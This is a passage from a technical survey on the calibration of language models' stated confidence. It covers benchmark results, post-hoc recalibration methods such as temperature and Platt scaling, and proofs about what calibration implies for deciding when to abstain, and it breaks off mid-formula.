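Tian and colleagues concluded that the confidence chat models state is often better calibrated than their own probabilities. Weeks later, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models were badly overconfident when they stated their confidence. They tested five models on eight datasets covering maths, logic, common sense, law and ethics. When the prompt simply asked for an answer and a confidence, average ECE ranged from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4. Average AUROC was 0.513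 for GPT-3, which is close to chance, and only 0.627 for GPT-4.

The two results are compatible, because the studies compared stated confidence with different things. Tian and colleagues compared it with the model's own probabilities, which were poorly calibrated. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback shifts probability towards the answers people prefer, regardless of how likely those answers are to be correct. They had no token probabilities for the commercial models, so they used the agreement among ten samples instead. If post-training makes a model repeat one answer, that agreement will be close to 100%, while the model can still write "80%" when asked. Stated confidence can therefore beat this measure without being well calibrated.

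The two studies also used different questions. Tian and colleagues, too, found large errors on hard questions. GPT-4's stated numbers had an ECE of 0.024 on trivia, which it mostly answered correctly, but 0.350 on TruthfulQA. Their main result concerned calibration, whereas Xiong and colleagues gave equal weight to ranking. When Tian and colleagues measured how accuracy rises as a model answers fewer questions, stated numbers had little or no advantage over agreement on TriviaQA. The area under that curve was 0.937 for GPT-4's stated numbers and 0.950 for agreement. For Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, it was 0.839 for stated numbers and 0.915 for agreement.

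Geng and colleagues, citing Xiong and colleagues, report that better prompts mostly improved calibration, but this did not always help with abstention. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, its ECE fell from 0.660 to 0.101, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.650 to 0.548. Reasoning made many more answers correct, while stated confidence stayed high. In an extreme case, GPT-4 answered 93.6% of GSM8K questions correctly and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence could not be used to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

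Agreement among repeated answers was more useful for ranking correct answers above wrong ones. With five samples, GPT-3.5's agreement score reached an AUROC of 0.927 on GSM8K and averaged 0.730 over five datasets, compared with 0.564 for a single confidence stated after reasoning. Xiong and colleagues also combined the two signals by weighting each sample by its stated confidence. If six samples give Canberra at 0.9, three give Sydney at 0.8 and one gives Melbourne at 0.5, the score for Canberra is 5.4/(5.4 + 2.4 + 0.5) = 0.65. With GPT-4, this combination beat plain agreement on five of six datasets but fell to an AUROC of 0.410 on GSM8K, so both methods averaged 0.669.

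### Commercial models in 2026

The broadest recent test of stated confidence is a preregistered one, meaning that the researchers published their planned analyses before running them. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 to reason, answer and state probabilities on six question sets. The average stated confidence was 88%, and 79% of the answers were correct. The average conceals large differences, as these four models show:

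| Model | Law-school logic puzzles: stated / correct | BoolQ: stated / correct | SciQ: stated / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% / 36% | 93% / 85% | 92% / 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% / 45% | 92% / 84% | 92% / 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% / 97% | 99% / 85% | 95% / 98% |
| GPT-o3 | 82% / 97% | 83% / 86% | 83% / 98% |

GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 percentage points on the puzzles and slightly underconfident on science questions. GPT-o3's stated confidence was 82% or 83% on all three sets, so a 90% confidence threshold might have withheld many of its correct answers. The puzzle figures come from just 86 questions because Michael and colleagues kept only those that every model answered in a usable format.

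The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the type of question. The model receives a person's sex and a minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. For the one-year range, the average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Between the two ranges, the true probability rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest, a pattern psychologists have long known in people as the hard-easy effect.

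Models marketed for reasoning did much better on LifeEval. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, against 0.48 for the other models. Part of this advantage may come from memory, since about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used the life tables. The hard-easy effect persisted in responses that showed no sign of using them.

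A second benchmark, ConfidenceBench, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, *Confidence Bench*, July 2026). A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The others tested spatial reasoning, calculation and the recall of exact words from books. The benchmark's baseline is a guesser who picks one of four options at random and always states 25% confidence, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

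Five of the 15 models scored worse than this guesser. The comparison is harsher than it sounds, because a guesser who is usually wrong, and says so, gets a low Brier score. A fairer baseline is a constant confidence equal to the model's own accuracy a, which has a Brier score of a(1 − a). The last column adds that figure for the five models and, for contrast, three of the best:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
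|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

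By this standard, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than a constant, and two of the five models did slightly better. The best models' stated confidence was clearly informative, but the mix of questions may have helped them. A model can separate many wrong answers from right ones just by recognizing unknowable questions and stating 25% for them. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about as well as the best models.

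Newer models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that search through documents for answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had an average stated confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a wider range of scores, and its confidence was closer to its accuracy. More accurate models are not always better calibrated. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of 300 multi-step tasks than a 32-billion-parameter model, but its stated confidence had a higher calibration error (0.248 against 0.125).

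The hard-easy effect is most extreme on research problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model for its probability of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, then compared these probabilities with the results. The average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model solved 10.3% of the conjectures. The AUROC was 0.714, so the probabilities helped in choosing which problems to try first. But the model solved only three of the nine conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 0.8.

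### Round numbers and usable thresholds

Models tend to state their confidence in a few round numbers. Xiong and colleagues found mostly multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and suggest that models imitate how people talk about confidence. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) gave six models a scale from 0 to 100, and each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and one value dominated. On LifeEval, 91% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% from reasoning models.

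An abstention threshold can only separate answers whose scores differ. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and uses four values:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong | Answer rate if this is the threshold | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 1 | 5% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 600 | 60 | 65% | 9.4% |
| 90% | 250 | 50 | 90% | 12.3% |
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 100% | 15.1% |

A user who tolerates 5% errors has to set the threshold at 100% and lose 95% of the answers. Every threshold from 91% to 95% selects the same answers, because no scores fall in between. Adding a random part of the group scored at 95% helps little. Thirty of those answers bring about three more errors, for a total of about 4 in 80, or 5%, at an answer rate of 8%. If a finer score made it possible to select 300 answers from that group with only 15 errors, the system could answer 350 questions with 16 errors, a selective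 error of 4.6% at an answer rate of 35%.

In their tests with examples in the prompt, Lin and colleagues replaced the single confidence number the model wrote with a finer score. They averaged the values of the five most probable tokens at that position, weighted by probability. Two answers that would both read "95%" can then get different scores. This method requires token probabilities, though, and it helps only if the small differences reflect accuracy.

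### The wording of the request

Stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers to 100 TriviaQA questions fixed and asked for the confidence scores again in equivalent words. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. At a threshold of 0.8, this reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions to answer or abstain.

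The wording of the confidence request seems to affect stated confidence more than the wording of the answer request. On the robustness measure in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), where higher is better, stated confidence scored 0.986 when only the answer request changed and 0.913 when the confidence request did. *Look It Up* (2025) reports more reassuring results. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, the scores under two wordings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 on 100 queries. However, the correlation would be perfect even if a new wording lowered every score by 0.1, which could push many answers below the threshold for answering.

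*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that chat models state higher confidence in an answer they gave themselves than in an identical one presented as the user's. A second-turn rating may therefore depend on whether the model gives it in the same conversation or a new one. For GPT-3.5 on SciQ, Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.234 when the model gave its answer and confidence together and 0.340 when it gave the confidence in a second turn. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* also points out that a new prompt usually changes the answers along with the confidence, so many published comparisons of prompts mix the two effects. A threshold chosen with one prompt needs retesting whenever the prompt changes.

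### Separating right from wrong answers

Abstention depends more on ranking than on calibration, and prompting does not reliably improve ranking. In a test of GPT-4.1 on 554 decisions about where to place an object, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.442 for token probabilities and 0.152 for stated confidence. The AUROC, which measures ranking, was almost the same, at 0.644 and 0.648. Stated confidence reflected the average error rate much more accurately, but a system that abstained on the lowest scores would have performed almost no better using it instead of token probabilities.

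Meyer and colleagues found better results on trivia. The stated confidence of two models had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. These values are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors. But they fit the earlier point about repeated errors, since all the samples supported the wrong answer in six of the 17 errors.

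The evidence on P(True) is just as uneven. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), P(True) had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models answering questions about tables. Gemini's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.507, while its stated confidence reached 0.812. *Not One Belief* (2026), by contrast, found that P(True) ranked answers well in conversations. Kadavath and colleagues got their best results from base models with 20 examples in the prompt, which may be why asking a chat model a true-or-false question without examples often works less well.

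When few errors are allowed, the highest confidence scores matter most, and an overall AUROC can mislead about how reliable they are. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) examined a similar case, the detection of unsafe or false text when at most 1% of acceptable texts may be flagged. Under that limit, stated scores caught 10% of the bad texts, or 15.5% if the model reasoned first, and token probabilities did better. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and a model called Jev on medical questions. On PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, 70% to 77% of questions were answered when only answers with a probability of at least 0.9 were accepted. Between 12% and 14% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with at most 10% if the scores had been calibrated.

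## Benchmark tests of post-hoc recalibration

If a model's confidence scores are too high, a developer can correct them without changing the model. Post-hoc recalibration fits a function on a labelled sample and applies it to every new score. The standard methods are older than language models and quick to fit. In benchmark tests they often reduce ECE by more than half, but they do little to improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

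### Four recalibration functions

Temperature scaling works on logits, the raw numbers that a model computes for its options before it turns them into probabilities. If K options have logits z₁, …, z_K, the method divides each by a temperature T:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1, the probabilities are the model's ordinary ones. If two options have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets e²/(e² + 1) = 88% at temperature 1 and e/(e + 1) = 73% at temperature 2. As T grows, all K probabilities approach 1/K. The most probable option stays the same, so the answer does not change. One usually chooses the T that makes the correct options in the labelled sample most probable overall.

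Platt scaling takes a single score s, converts it to log-odds, and fits a slope a and a shift b:

q = σ(a × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b)

A score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the new score is 0.81, the same as temperature scaling with two options at T = 2. Changing b to −1 lowers it to 0.62. The shift b matters because temperature scaling can never move a single score from above 0.5 to below it, since dividing positive log-odds by a temperature leaves them positive.

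Histogram binning sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin in the labelled sample. In the invented test of 100 questions, it would turn 0.95 into 0.90, 0.75 into 0.60 and 0.40 into 0.30. Isotonic regression chooses the bins itself. It looks for the function f that minimizes

Σᵢ (f(sᵢ) − outcomeᵢ)², where f may never decrease as the score rises

Suppose four equally large groups of answers, ordered from lowest to highest score, have accuracies of 30%, 60%, 50% and 90%. The two middle groups are out of order, so isotonic regression merges them and gives both a score of 0.55. *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of recalibration methods, also includes a hybrid that applies Platt scaling before binning.

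Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the scores in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression and histogram binning can give different scores the same new value, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two options, because the result depends on all the probabilities. Suppose the top option has a probability of 0.60 on two questions, with one other option at 0.40 on the first and four others at 0.10 each on the second. At T = 2, the top probability falls to 0.55 on the first question and 0.38 on the second. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), one group of decisions had a median score of 0.999 before temperature scaling, which spread the middle 80% of the group from 0.41 to 0.93.

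### Recalibrating free text

Free text has no fixed list of options with a logit for each, so a developer can either apply a temperature to every token's probabilities before combining them, or combine them first and recalibrate the result. The second method also works for agreement between repeated answers and for stated confidence, because it needs only a labelled sample with a score for each answer and a mark of right or wrong. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), for example, averages the logits of an answer's tokens into z̄ and computes σ(a × z̄ + b).

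Platt scaling of stated confidence requires capping scores of 100% at a value such as 99%, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. A more basic limit is that any recalibration method that uses only a single score gives the same new score to all answers that had the same original score. If a model states 95% for both a well-known fact and a popular misconception, recalibration might lower both to 80%, but it cannot give them different scores.

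### Results with a labelled sample

Temperature scaling became a standard method after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) tested it on image and document classifiers. One network, which sorted small images into 100 categories, had an ECE of 0.165 before recalibration. Fitted on 5,000 labelled images, temperature scaling reduced ECE to 0.013, histogram binning to 0.027 and isotonic regression to 0.050. A more flexible method with about 10,000 parameters raised it to 0.255 because it fitted chance patterns in the labelled sample.

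Temperature scaling has been less dependable for the stated confidence of language models. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. Shen fitted each function on 200 labelled questions per dataset and measured ECE on the rest. The table shows five of the 22 combinations of model and dataset:

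| Model and dataset | Accuracy | AUROC before and after Platt | ECE before | ECE after Platt | ECE after isotonic | ECE after temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.516 | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.262 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.509 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 69.2% | 0.581 | 0.211 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.629 | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.119 |
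| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.655 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.033 |

The smallest Gemma model stated high confidence but was right only about a quarter of the time. Temperature scaling could not bring its scores below 0.5, but Platt scaling could lower them to about its actual accuracy. After Platt scaling, the ECE was 0.030 and the AUROC was 0.516, so the scores mostly reflect the model's low overall accuracy and are almost useless for choosing which questions it should answer.

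Shen writes that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration in every case, but the last row is an exception. The model in that row was already well calibrated, and a function fitted on 200 questions added more error than it removed. Isotonic regression also reduced the average number of distinct scores from 20.2 to 5.3. In the worst cases it left only one, so a system using that score could only answer every question or abstain from all of them.

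Temperature scaling showed the same weakness in two other tests. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), the stated confidence of a 3-billion-parameter Llama had an ECE of 0.568 on PopQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Fitted on a labelled half of the data, temperature scaling reduced this to 0.302, histogram binning to 0.147, isotonic regression to 0.075 and Platt scaling to 0.008. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 school and university subjects, temperature scaling did best, reducing ECE from 0.176 to 0.021, while histogram binning raised it to 0.232. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that temperature scaling was generally ineffective for code revision, while the other three methods performed about equally well.

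*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tests recalibration on free-text answers from five open models to three sets of maths problems. It measures confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. Isotonic regression lowered ECE for all 15 combinations of model and problem set, each time by more than temperature scaling. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama on GSMHard, a harder version of GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.622 to 0.064 with isotonic regression and to 0.091 with temperature scaling.

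Just 50 labelled answers produced much of the improvement. Recalibration needed fewer labels on harder problems, because only errors reveal overconfidence. If a model is right 94% of the time, a random sample of 50 answers contains about three errors, too few to estimate how accuracy varies with the confidence score.

The same shortage of errors can also damage the ranking of answers by confidence. Ma and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. For a Qwen3 model that solved 94% of the problems in one dataset, the fitted slope was negative, so the recalibrated score ranked the answers in reverse order. ECE still fell from 0.058 to 0.032, so a developer who checked only ECE would have concluded that the recalibration had worked.

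Recalibration can also appear to improve abstention when it only changes how many answers clear a threshold. In the invented test of 100 questions, a threshold of 0.7 on the original scores gives an answer rate of 80% and a selective error of 25%. After histogram binning, the same threshold gives an answer rate of 40% and a selective error of 10%. Raising the original threshold to 0.9 would have given the same result. Recalibration therefore adds no new combination of answer rate and selective error, but it does make a threshold easier to choose, since a score of 0.9 now corresponds to about 90% accuracy on similar questions.

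### Using features and groups of questions

To improve the ranking, a recalibration function needs more information than the score. Geng and colleagues describe feature-based calibrators, which are classifiers that predict whether an answer is correct from the model's score together with features of the input. A simple version extends Platt scaling:

q = σ(a × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b + c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …)

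The features f might be the length of the question or whether it involves a calculation, and the weights c come from the labelled sample. Two answers with the same original score can now get different new scores. But more features require more labels, for the same reason that Guo and colleagues' most flexible method failed.

Recalibration can also use a model's hidden states as features. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested 36 combinations of nine open reasoning models and five datasets. One comparison used 400 labelled questions per dataset, half to train a probe on the hidden states and half to recalibrate the probe's output with isotonic regression. Average ECE was 0.051, against 0.197 for the models' token probabilities, and AUROC was 0.732 against 0.655. The probe accounts for the better ranking, because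 isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers.

Multicalibration uses groups of questions for a different purpose. Ordinary calibration allows errors in opposite directions to cancel out. Suppose that a model gives a score of 0.8 to 50 answers about state capitals, of which 95% are correct, and to 50 citations of academic papers, of which 65% are correct. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the scores are perfectly calibrated, although they are too low for capitals and too high for citations. Multicalibration requires that for every score q and every group G in a chosen collection,

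P(answer is correct | score = q and question is in G) = q

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) forms groups by clustering similar questions or by asking the model yes/no questions about each one. The groups may overlap, so a question can belong to both "mathematics" and "school level". The basic algorithm rounds the confidence scores to a grid and finds the combination of group and score with the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers affected. It shifts those scores by the gap and repeats the search until no large gap remains.

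Some combinations contain very few labelled answers, so the algorithm easily overfits. Detommaso and colleagues therefore wrote a second version that adjusts larger sets of answers, uses a formula like Platt's for each adjustment, and stops when the error on held-out answers no longer falls. They tested both versions with four models on 16 topics from MMLU and measured the squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each topic. The average across topics was 0.091 before recalibration, 0.041 with the basic algorithm and 0.023 with the improved version. A single Platt-style function for all questions already achieved 0.027, so most of the benefit in this test came from ordinary recalibration. Multicalibration helped more on some topics, such as security, where the squared gap was 0.024 compared with 0.038 for the single function.

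### Recalibration without labels

Labelling answers as right or wrong is expensive in fields such as medicine, so researchers have looked for a substitute. One candidate is the base model, which is often better calibrated than the post-trained version. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave both models the same unlabelled multiple-choice questions, then chose the temperature that brought the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

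Their method, DACA, uses only questions on which the two models choose the same option. Suppose the post-trained model chooses B and gives it a probability of 0.95, while the base model prefers A and so gives B only 0.20. The post-trained model may well be right about B. Matching its confidence to the base model's on such questions would raise the temperature too far and make the post-trained model underconfident.

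DACA lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070 on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, using a Gemma base model as its reference. It also lowered a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's average ECE across the 57 subjects of MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.097 for temperature scaling with labels. Temperature scaling was at a disadvantage because it had only a small labelled sample for each subject.

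*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, also uses questions on which the models disagree, but gives them less weight. The weight depends on how close the post-trained model's answer came to being the base model's top answer. If the base model gives its top answer a probability of 0.40 and the post-trained model's answer 0.30, the support is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If the average support from other base models is 0.80, the question gets a weight of 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. Across 12 models on MedMCQA, average ECE was 0.051 with SupportCal, compared with 0.067 with DACA.

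For free text, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, pass the post-trained model's answer through the base model and use the average of the base model's token probabilities as the score. The table shows the resulting ECE for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on four sets of factual questions:

| Dataset | Original token probabilities | Base model's probabilities, no labels | Temperature scaling with labels |
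|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.091 |

On TriviaQA, the base model worked almost as well as labels. On the other three datasets, it left two to five times as much error as labels did. A developer without labels could not have told which case applied.

Agreement between a model's answers can also replace labels. In BASC, a method from Zollo and colleagues, the model answers each unlabelled question twice, and only whether the two answers agree is recorded. Isotonic regression then treats agreement as correctness. If 100 answers have token-probability scores near 0.9 and the second answer matches the first in 70 cases, the new score for answers in that range is about 0.7. Once the function is fitted, the model has to answer each new question only once.

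With 400 unlabelled questions per dataset, BASC lowered the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069, while AUROC fell from 0.655 to 0.647. When Zollo and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden states to predict agreement, using five answers per training question, AUROC rose to 0.708 and ECE was 0.084. The method is proven to calibrate scores only to agreement, not correctness, so errors that a model repeats still get high scores.

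### Correcting bias towards labels and option positions

The bias corrections that Geng and colleagues also call "calibration" can change the answer as well as its score. For example, a prompt for classifying film reviews may make "positive" more probable regardless of what the review says. Contextual calibration, a method from 2021, measures this bias by replacing the review with content-free text such as "N/A" or an empty string. It then divides each label's probability for the real review by its probability for the content-free text.

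Suppose the content-free prompt gives 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", and a real review gets 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the review's probabilities by the content-free ones gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become about 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from positive to negative. Domain-context calibration makes the same correction but estimates the bias by averaging over several samples of random text of typical length, because a single phrase such as "N/A" may have its own associations.

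Reweighting by pointwise mutual information (PMI) addresses a similar problem when the options are words or phrases. A common phrase can be more probable than a rare one even if the rare one fits the question better. The method scores each option by

log P(option | question) − log P(option | neutral prompt for the same task)

If "a dog" has a probability of 0.040 after the neutral prompt and 0.020 after the question, the question has made it half as probable. If "an axolotl" goes from 0.001 to 0.006, it has become six times as probable, so the method chooses "an axolotl". The scores rank the options but are not probabilities of being correct.

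PriDe corrects a model's bias towards particular option letters. It treats the observed probability of a letter as proportional to the bias towards that letter, which is assumed to be fixed, multiplied by the probability the model would give the option's content without the bias. It estimates the bias by reordering the contents on a small number of questions. Suppose a model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, then gives each letter 0.5 after the contents are swapped. Averaging the logarithms for each letter and rescaling gives a bias of about 0.67 towards A and 0.33 towards B. Dividing the observed probabilities by the bias and rescaling gives the content that was first under A a probability of 0.67 in both orders. The remaining questions need only one order because PriDe reuses the estimated bias.

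Position bias can also distort a benchmark. In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a system that always chose A would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, always choosing A scored 24.8%. Any measurement of calibration on the unshuffled version would have compared confidence with an inflated accuracy.

All four bias corrections can raise accuracy without making confidence match it, because none of them uses marked answers. Suppose 100 reviews all get the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 from the example above, and 75 of them are negative. The correction raises accuracy from 25% to 75%, but the corrected confidence is 0.61, 14 percentage points too low. If only 55 of the reviews were negative, accuracy would be 55% and the same confidence would be six points too high.

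Tests of CAPE, a related method that averages a model's predictions over different orders of the options, suggest that removing position bias corrects only part of the miscalibration. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on MedMCQA, Luo, Lin and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.380 without correction, 0.213 with CAPE and 0.054 with DACA. CAPE removed less than half of the calibration error, and most of the rest disappeared only when DACA's fitted temperature made the scores less extreme.

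## Proofs about what calibration does and does not imply for abstention

Benchmarks measure how closely a model's scores match its accuracy on one set of questions, while proofs can show what a match would imply for any set. The strongest argument for calibration is a short proof. If scores are exactly calibrated and a system answers only when the score is at least t, its accuracy on those answers is at least t. However, the proof requires exact calibration, and it doesn't show how many questions the system will answer or whether anyone can check the calibration.

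### What exact calibration guarantees

Let S be the confidence score of an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The scores are exactly calibrated if E[Y | S] = S, where E stands for an average over questions. For any threshold t that some answers reach,

accuracy among accepted answers = E[Y | S ≥ t] = E[S | S ≥ t] ≥ t

Suppose a model answers only when its confidence score S is at least t, and let Y be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the scores are calibrated, the accuracy at each score equals the score, so the average of Y over the answered questions equals the average of S. Each of those scores is at least t, so their average is too. The selective error, which is the error rate on answered questions, is therefore at most 1 − t, and it is lower if many scores are well above t.

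In the invented test of 100 questions, histogram binning changes the scores to 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, which match the accuracy of each bin. With a threshold of 0.6, the system answers 80 questions with an average score of 0.75 and gets 60 (75%) right.

Calibration also justifies using the score in Chow's rule. If an error loses λ points, answering whenever the calibrated score is at least λ/(1 + λ) earns at least as many points on average as any other rule that uses only the score.

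The proof applies only if the system selects answers by the calibrated score itself. In the earlier example of state capitals and citations, the score of 0.8 is calibrated overall, but if a separate filter lets only the citations through, the accuracy at that score is 65%. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, define a stricter property for this case, which requires the scores to match accuracy among the accepted answers:

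E[Y | S = s, answer accepted] = s

### How a small average error can affect the answered questions

Real scores are at best approximately calibrated. The exact version of ECE, without bins, is the average gap E|E[Y | S] − S| over all questions. If c is the answer rate, then

|accuracy among answers − mean score among answers| ≤ ECE / c

The answered questions can account for the whole of the ECE but no more, and dividing by c turns their share into an average gap per answer. With an ECE of 0.02 and an answer rate of 5%, confidence can exceed accuracy by 0.02/0.05 = 0.40, or 40 percentage points. The following example with 1,000 questions reaches that limit:

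| Questions | Score | Correct | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 0.60 | 570 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 28 | 0.56 | 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 |

A system with a threshold of 0.9 would answer the 50 questions in the second row and get 22 of them wrong. Its selective error would be 44%, although the scores imply 4%. The ECE of 0.02 is lower than most of those in the previous section's recalibration tests. If the system answered half the questions, the same ECE would allow a gap of at most four percentage points between the actual and implied error rates, so ECE is least informative about systems that answer few questions.

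A low ECE does limit the average loss from bad decisions. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a user treats the scores as true probabilities, their loss is at most the ECE above that of the best rule based on the same score. In the points used here, the limit is (1 + λ) × ECE per question. With λ = 9 and an ECE of 0.02, the limit is 0.2 points per question, or 200 points over 1,000 questions. The system in the table stays within this limit but scores 28 − 22 × 9 = −170 points, while abstaining on every question would score zero.

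### Calibrated scores that cannot separate right from wrong

Even exact calibration does not make a score useful for deciding when to abstain. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. Its ECE is close to zero and its AUROC is 0.5. The model answers every question and gets 70% wrong if the threshold is 0.3 or below, and it answers none if the threshold is any higher.

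*Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) shows that a score is calibrated if and only if it can be produced by sorting questions into groups, by any rule, and giving each answer its group's accuracy as its score. The score is the true probability that the answer is correct if each group contains a single question, and the constant in Grimbly's example if one group contains all questions. Sorting questions by their first letter would also produce a calibrated score, but it would be of little use.

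Some real scores are close to the constant, such as those of the smallest Gemma model in Shen's test after Platt scaling. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* therefore treats learning a more informative score, calibrating it and applying a threshold as separate operations.

### Recalibration and the order of answers

Platt scaling with a positive slope, like any other strictly increasing function m of a single score, leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. The proof takes one line:

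m(S) ≥ m(t) exactly when S ≥ t

Any set of answers that a threshold on the new scores can select is therefore also available with a threshold on the old ones.

Grimbly tested seven open models on AfriMMLU, which has 500 multiple-choice questions in each of 16 African languages. For each model, Grimbly used the error rate on all the English questions as the limit, then measured the share of African-language questions the model could answer without exceeding that error rate, starting with the answers it was most confident in. The average share was 7.6%. Platt scaling, fitted separately for each language, reduced ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share was still 7.5% on the questions held out for this comparison.

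A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised the share to 50.8%. Low accuracy in the African languages therefore explains about half of the shortfall from 100%, and poor ranking explains the rest. Even the 7.6% is optimistic, because Grimbly chose each threshold knowing the correct answers.

The proof covers a single function applied to all answers. Separate functions for each language keep the order of answers within a language but can change it across languages. If an English answer and a Wolof answer both score 0.9, and recalibration changes the scores to 0.85 and 0.40, a service with one threshold for all languages could now accept the first and reject the second, which was impossible before. The improvement comes from using the language as extra information.

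Temperature scaling over more than two options is the exception mentioned in the previous section, and a formula shows why. Let rⱼ = exp(zⱼ − z_top) for every option except the most probable one. The confidence in the top option at temperature T is then

s_T = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ rⱼ^(1/T))

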